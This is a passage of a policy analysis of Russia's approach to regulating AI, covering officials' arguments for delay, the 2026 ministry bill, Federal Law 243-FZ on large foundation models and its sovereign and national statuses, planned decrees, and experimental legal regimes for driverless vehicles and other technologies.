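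These remarks show no change of position, because he wanted a statute both times. The AI bill his ministry published in March 2026 is consistent with this, although it is only indirect evidence of what he thinks.

### The case for waiting

Dmitry Grigorenko, deputy prime minister and head of the Government's staff until October 2026, most often argued for testing before legislating. In February 2025 he said that Russia would not legislate on AI for the next two years. He said early restrictions could slow development and the Government wanted to watch what other countries did first, www1.ru reported.

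A year later his office described a "flexible" framework law. It would restrict AI mainly in health care, education, the courts and public safety, and commercial firms would face no new requirements for now, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026). On 8 April 2026 Grigorenko said it was time for "certain rules". He also said that more than 20 million Russians were using AI services, according to TASS's *Over 20 mln Russians use AI services*.

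Shadaev changed his mind about the date after 14 months, but not about the principle. He explained it most fully in a September interview with Vesti. He said that programmers do not start from a rulebook, and that while a technology is growing fast, officials don't know what to regulate and their rules may be obsolete almost at once. He rejected both extremes and said the state's skill lies in introducing the right rules at the right moment. In October he told an international forum that the question of rules arises once a technology is in mass use, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Government's newspaper.

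The point about ignorance is sound and is the best reason for having regimes. The point about speed is weaker. *Закон для нейросети* (Bobrov, 2026), which collects industry views, cites Valentin Malykh, who runs language-model development at MWS AI, part of the telecoms group MTS. He said that leading new models came out about every ten days in 2025 and now come out every week, while a bill took about half a year to pass in the last Duma. If that gap was a reason to wait in 2025, it was a stronger reason in 2026. The number of users explains the change of policy more convincingly, but Grigorenko does not seem to have said beforehand how many users would justify it.

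Elvira Nabiullina, who heads the Bank of Russia, told a bankers' congress in May 2026 that overregulation was the main risk for AI development. She said everything would come to a standstill if the state started imposing detailed restrictions because of risks that not everyone understands. But she also wanted the law to define basic concepts and encourage Russian models, according to Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026). The heads of two large banks, which would have to obey the rules, went further. Andrei Kostin of VTB asked for the most liberal legislation possible, because Russia is far behind the United States and China, and Vladimir Verkhoshinsky of Alfa Bank said there was no need to regulate yet.

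The Bank of Russia has tried a softer method, sending financial firms a code of ethics for AI in July 2025 (Pashchenko, 2026, *Законопроект об искусственном интеллекте*). It can also set up experimental legal regimes in finance, but none of the 19 regimes in RAPSI's June count was financial. Nabiullina's worry about poorly understood risks would be a good reason to start one.

Some officials wanted a law much earlier. Alexander Khinshtein, then chair of the Duma's information policy committee, said in April 2024 that AI needed a separate law that did not hamper its development. He complained that only two existing laws mentioned AI, and only in passing, according to Interfax's *AI law necessary in Russia* (2024). Others wanted to wait even after the law had passed. In September 2026 the presidential aide Maxim Oreshkin said Russia had to mature before regulating AI, since old approaches might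 not work, Prime reported.

### From a broad bill to a narrow law

Shadaev's ministry published its AI bill on 18 March 2026, about 13 months into Grigorenko's two years. Pashchenko calls it the first AI bill officially published by a federal executive body. The public could comment until 15 April.

The bill gave separate duties to model developers, system operators, service owners and users. According to the law firm KKMP, a company that put its own interface or filters on someone else's model would have been an operator, and also a service owner if it offered the result to outside users. An online shop with a customer-service chatbot could have been both. Operators would have had to test their systems for possible misuse, according to Digital Policy Alert's notice on the consultation (2026).

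Pashchenko objected that the bill left the most important matters to later decrees, including the criteria for risk, the safety requirements and the method for checking compliance. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026) report in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* that lawyers, businesses and even organisations linked to the Government also criticised it. They write that different interest groups seemed to have drafted parts of the bill independently, and that it gave officials wide new powers without resolving the industry's legal problems.

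By 22 June the ministry's broad bill had become a 13-article text on large models and state support for them, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). Elena Butaeva, a legal scholar in Kaliningrad, writes in *Закон об ИИ признает, что искусственный интеллект может быть лучше человека* (2026) that the bill lost eight articles, all of them substantial. She thinks deputies hurried because the industry had asked them to. The Duma passed the bill on 8 July, the Federation Council approved it on 17 July, and Putin signed it as Federal Law 243-FZ on 26 July.

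The fate of the March bill gives Grigorenko's argument some support. The ministry tried to regulate the whole field and had to retreat, as one would expect if officials did not yet know what to regulate. But bad drafting could explain the retreat equally well.

A regime could have helped with either problem. If several chatbot companies had worked under the four roles for a year, the ministry would have seen whether a firm could tell which role it had. But the "legal barrier" condition made such a regime difficult until the sandbox amendment removed that condition in late June 2026, and by then the ministry had already dropped most of the roles. The companies' years of ordinary commercial experience with chatbots had some value, but they could not show how rules that nobody had yet applied would work.

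### What Law 243-FZ regulates

The law covers "large foundation models", which must have at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), serve as a basis for various kinds of software, and be usable for many different tasks. Software that only drives a truck fails the third condition, however large it is. Kuteynikov and Popovets call the size threshold crude because it includes fairly small open models that run on local hardware as well as enormous ones. The law may also cover foreign models available to users in Russia.

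Most of the substance concerns two statuses that a Russian developer can seek, "sovereign" and "national". For either one, Russian citizens or public bodies must control the developer, and the model must answer queries and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. It must also comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The two differ in where the technology comes from:

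- **Sovereign:** a Russian company carries out the development at every stage and can reproduce the whole process, including training.
- **National:** a Russian company controls the model's essential characteristics but may build on open-source components, including foreign ones.

Goncharuk reports that a ministry official, Roman Kuznetsov, gave Sberbank's GigaChat as an example of a sovereign model and YandexGPT as an example of a national one. Even GigaChat has an architecture modelled on that of the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Kuteynikov and Popovets. Grigorenko was heading to Sberbank when he left the Government in October, and the bank said its supervisory board would consider him on 10 November for deputy chairman. Vesti reported that Shadaev thanked him for resolving many disagreements, without saying which.

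Developers of sovereign and national models must secure them, write operating rules and keep technical documentation. In return they can get state support and may train on protected works that they obtained lawfully or that are freely accessible, as Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out. The Government may also reserve some uses, such as state information systems, for their models, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Websites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let users label AI-made content, but users need not do so.

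Grigorenko's promise was not formally kept, because Putin signed the law after 17 months. The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, but the duties do not start until 1 March 2027, so developers will have had slightly more than two years before they must comply.

### What it leaves to regimes and other laws

The final text lacks the March bill's detailed division of liability. People who break the law will be liable, but SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) points out that the authorities have not yet set specific penalties. An injured person still has to rely on the Civil Code and, inside an experimental regime, on the 2024 amendments. Butaeva also criticises the law for leaving out users, whose rights and duties she thinks it should define.

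The law also leaves out most uses of AI. When Senator Ivan Abramov asked whether the state would support models that recognise, predict or analyse, Grigorenko answered that the law focused on large foundation models at this stage, though support measures under discussion would be broader. Models that recognise, predict or analyse are the closest to what the vehicle and medical regimes test.

If a hospital uses a program that only reads X-rays, health law applies, or the special rules of a medical regime if the hospital has joined one. If it also uses an assistant based on GigaChat, Law 243-FZ governs Sberbank's work on the model, but health law still governs what the hospital does with it. Driverless trucks stay in their regime until the vehicle bill passes. According to the Moskva agency, other federal laws and presidential acts can add special rules for foundation models in fields such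 as defence, policing and road safety.

### What the decrees would add

Much of the law cannot work until the Government specifies the details. Bobrov reports that Shadaev's ministry said in October it was preparing six decrees. SL Legal describes a draft that would make the ministry the main AI regulator. The ministry would then have far more power over foundation models than it has over the experimental legal regimes.

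The most contentious decree concerns the check on law and values. Kuteynikov and Popovets, citing Vedomosti, report that the ministry is drafting it with the FSB and FSTEC, a technical-security and export-control agency. A developer would disclose its model's architecture and filters. Accredited laboratories would then test the model's answers and try to get past its safeguards, and the ministry would make the final decision. A presidential decree already lists the values, and officials plan to turn the list into a benchmark with the industry. The Government had not adopted the draft by early October.

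In late November an expert told Business FM that the ministry's rules could slow Russian models down by burdening companies with bureaucracy. Senator Klishas had raised a similar worry in July, when he asked how the Government would keep excessive barriers out of the decrees. Grigorenko replied that the Government's strategy was to take small steps. But a short law does not guarantee small steps if a ministry can add heavy requirements afterwards. The values check would be good to test first. Two laboratories could assess the same three models, and if they reached different verdicts, the benchmark would not be ready for use in deciding who gets state support.

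Some of what the ministry dropped may come back. In October a group of experts published a draft law on the safe use of AI, with a register of trusted systems, a right to refuse to deal with AI in certain cases, and human review of significant decisions. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, said in July that deputies must return to the new law's main provisions before the end of the year, according to the State Duma's website. But in September Grigorenko said no second package was under discussion.

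### Objections to relying on regimes

One objection to experimental regimes is that they can delay a permanent law indefinitely. Senator Ivan Evstifeev came close to this objection on 28 October 2026, when he called for a timely move to permanent regulation of unmanned systems. Without a federal law, he said, companies struggle to expand solutions they have already tested, and investors and operators face uncertainty. The Government had widened the truck regime from 13 regions to 46 during 2026, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported, and delivery robots were working in 34 regions. The truck regime was large for an experiment, covering more than half of the 89 regions that Russia claims.

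Defenders of extensions usually say they keep a useful service running while officials prepare permanent rules, as officials were doing in this case. Artem Yurenkov of the Ministry of Transport replied to Evstifeev that the ministry's bill would allow the vehicles on all Russian roads, and the Government sent it to the Duma about two weeks later. But the ministry had been working on the bill since 2021, so the regime also made a long delay easier to tolerate. Evstifeev also wanted the law to divide liability clearly among owner, manufacturer and operator, which the bill does not fully do.

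A long regime could also favour the firms already inside it, which can carry paying freight and collect data on public roads while competitors wait for admission. Others can apply to join, but the wait may be long where each new firm needs a Government decree. Still, the participants do not seem to be trying to keep competitors out, since vehicle companies were asking deputies in November to pass the permanent law faster. Permanent rules could also favour established firms. Bobrov notes that large companies can afford expert reviews and tests that might be too expensive for a small developer.

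The objection that regimes protect bystanders poorly is harder to answer, because the insurance and investigations added in 2024 help a pedestrian only after an accident. Solomatin (2025), in *Экспериментальные правовые режимы как инструмент противодействия дегуманизации технологий*, treats the regimes as a way to prevent abuse and protect basic rights as technology spreads. This argument is most persuasive when the alternative is no special rules. A company that sells hiring software needs no regime, so it doesn't have to buy liability insurance under the sandbox law, and no ministry has to investigate if the software wrongly rejects someone. Russia's policy of waiting has therefore given the rejected applicant even less protection than the pedestrian has had under the testing regimes.
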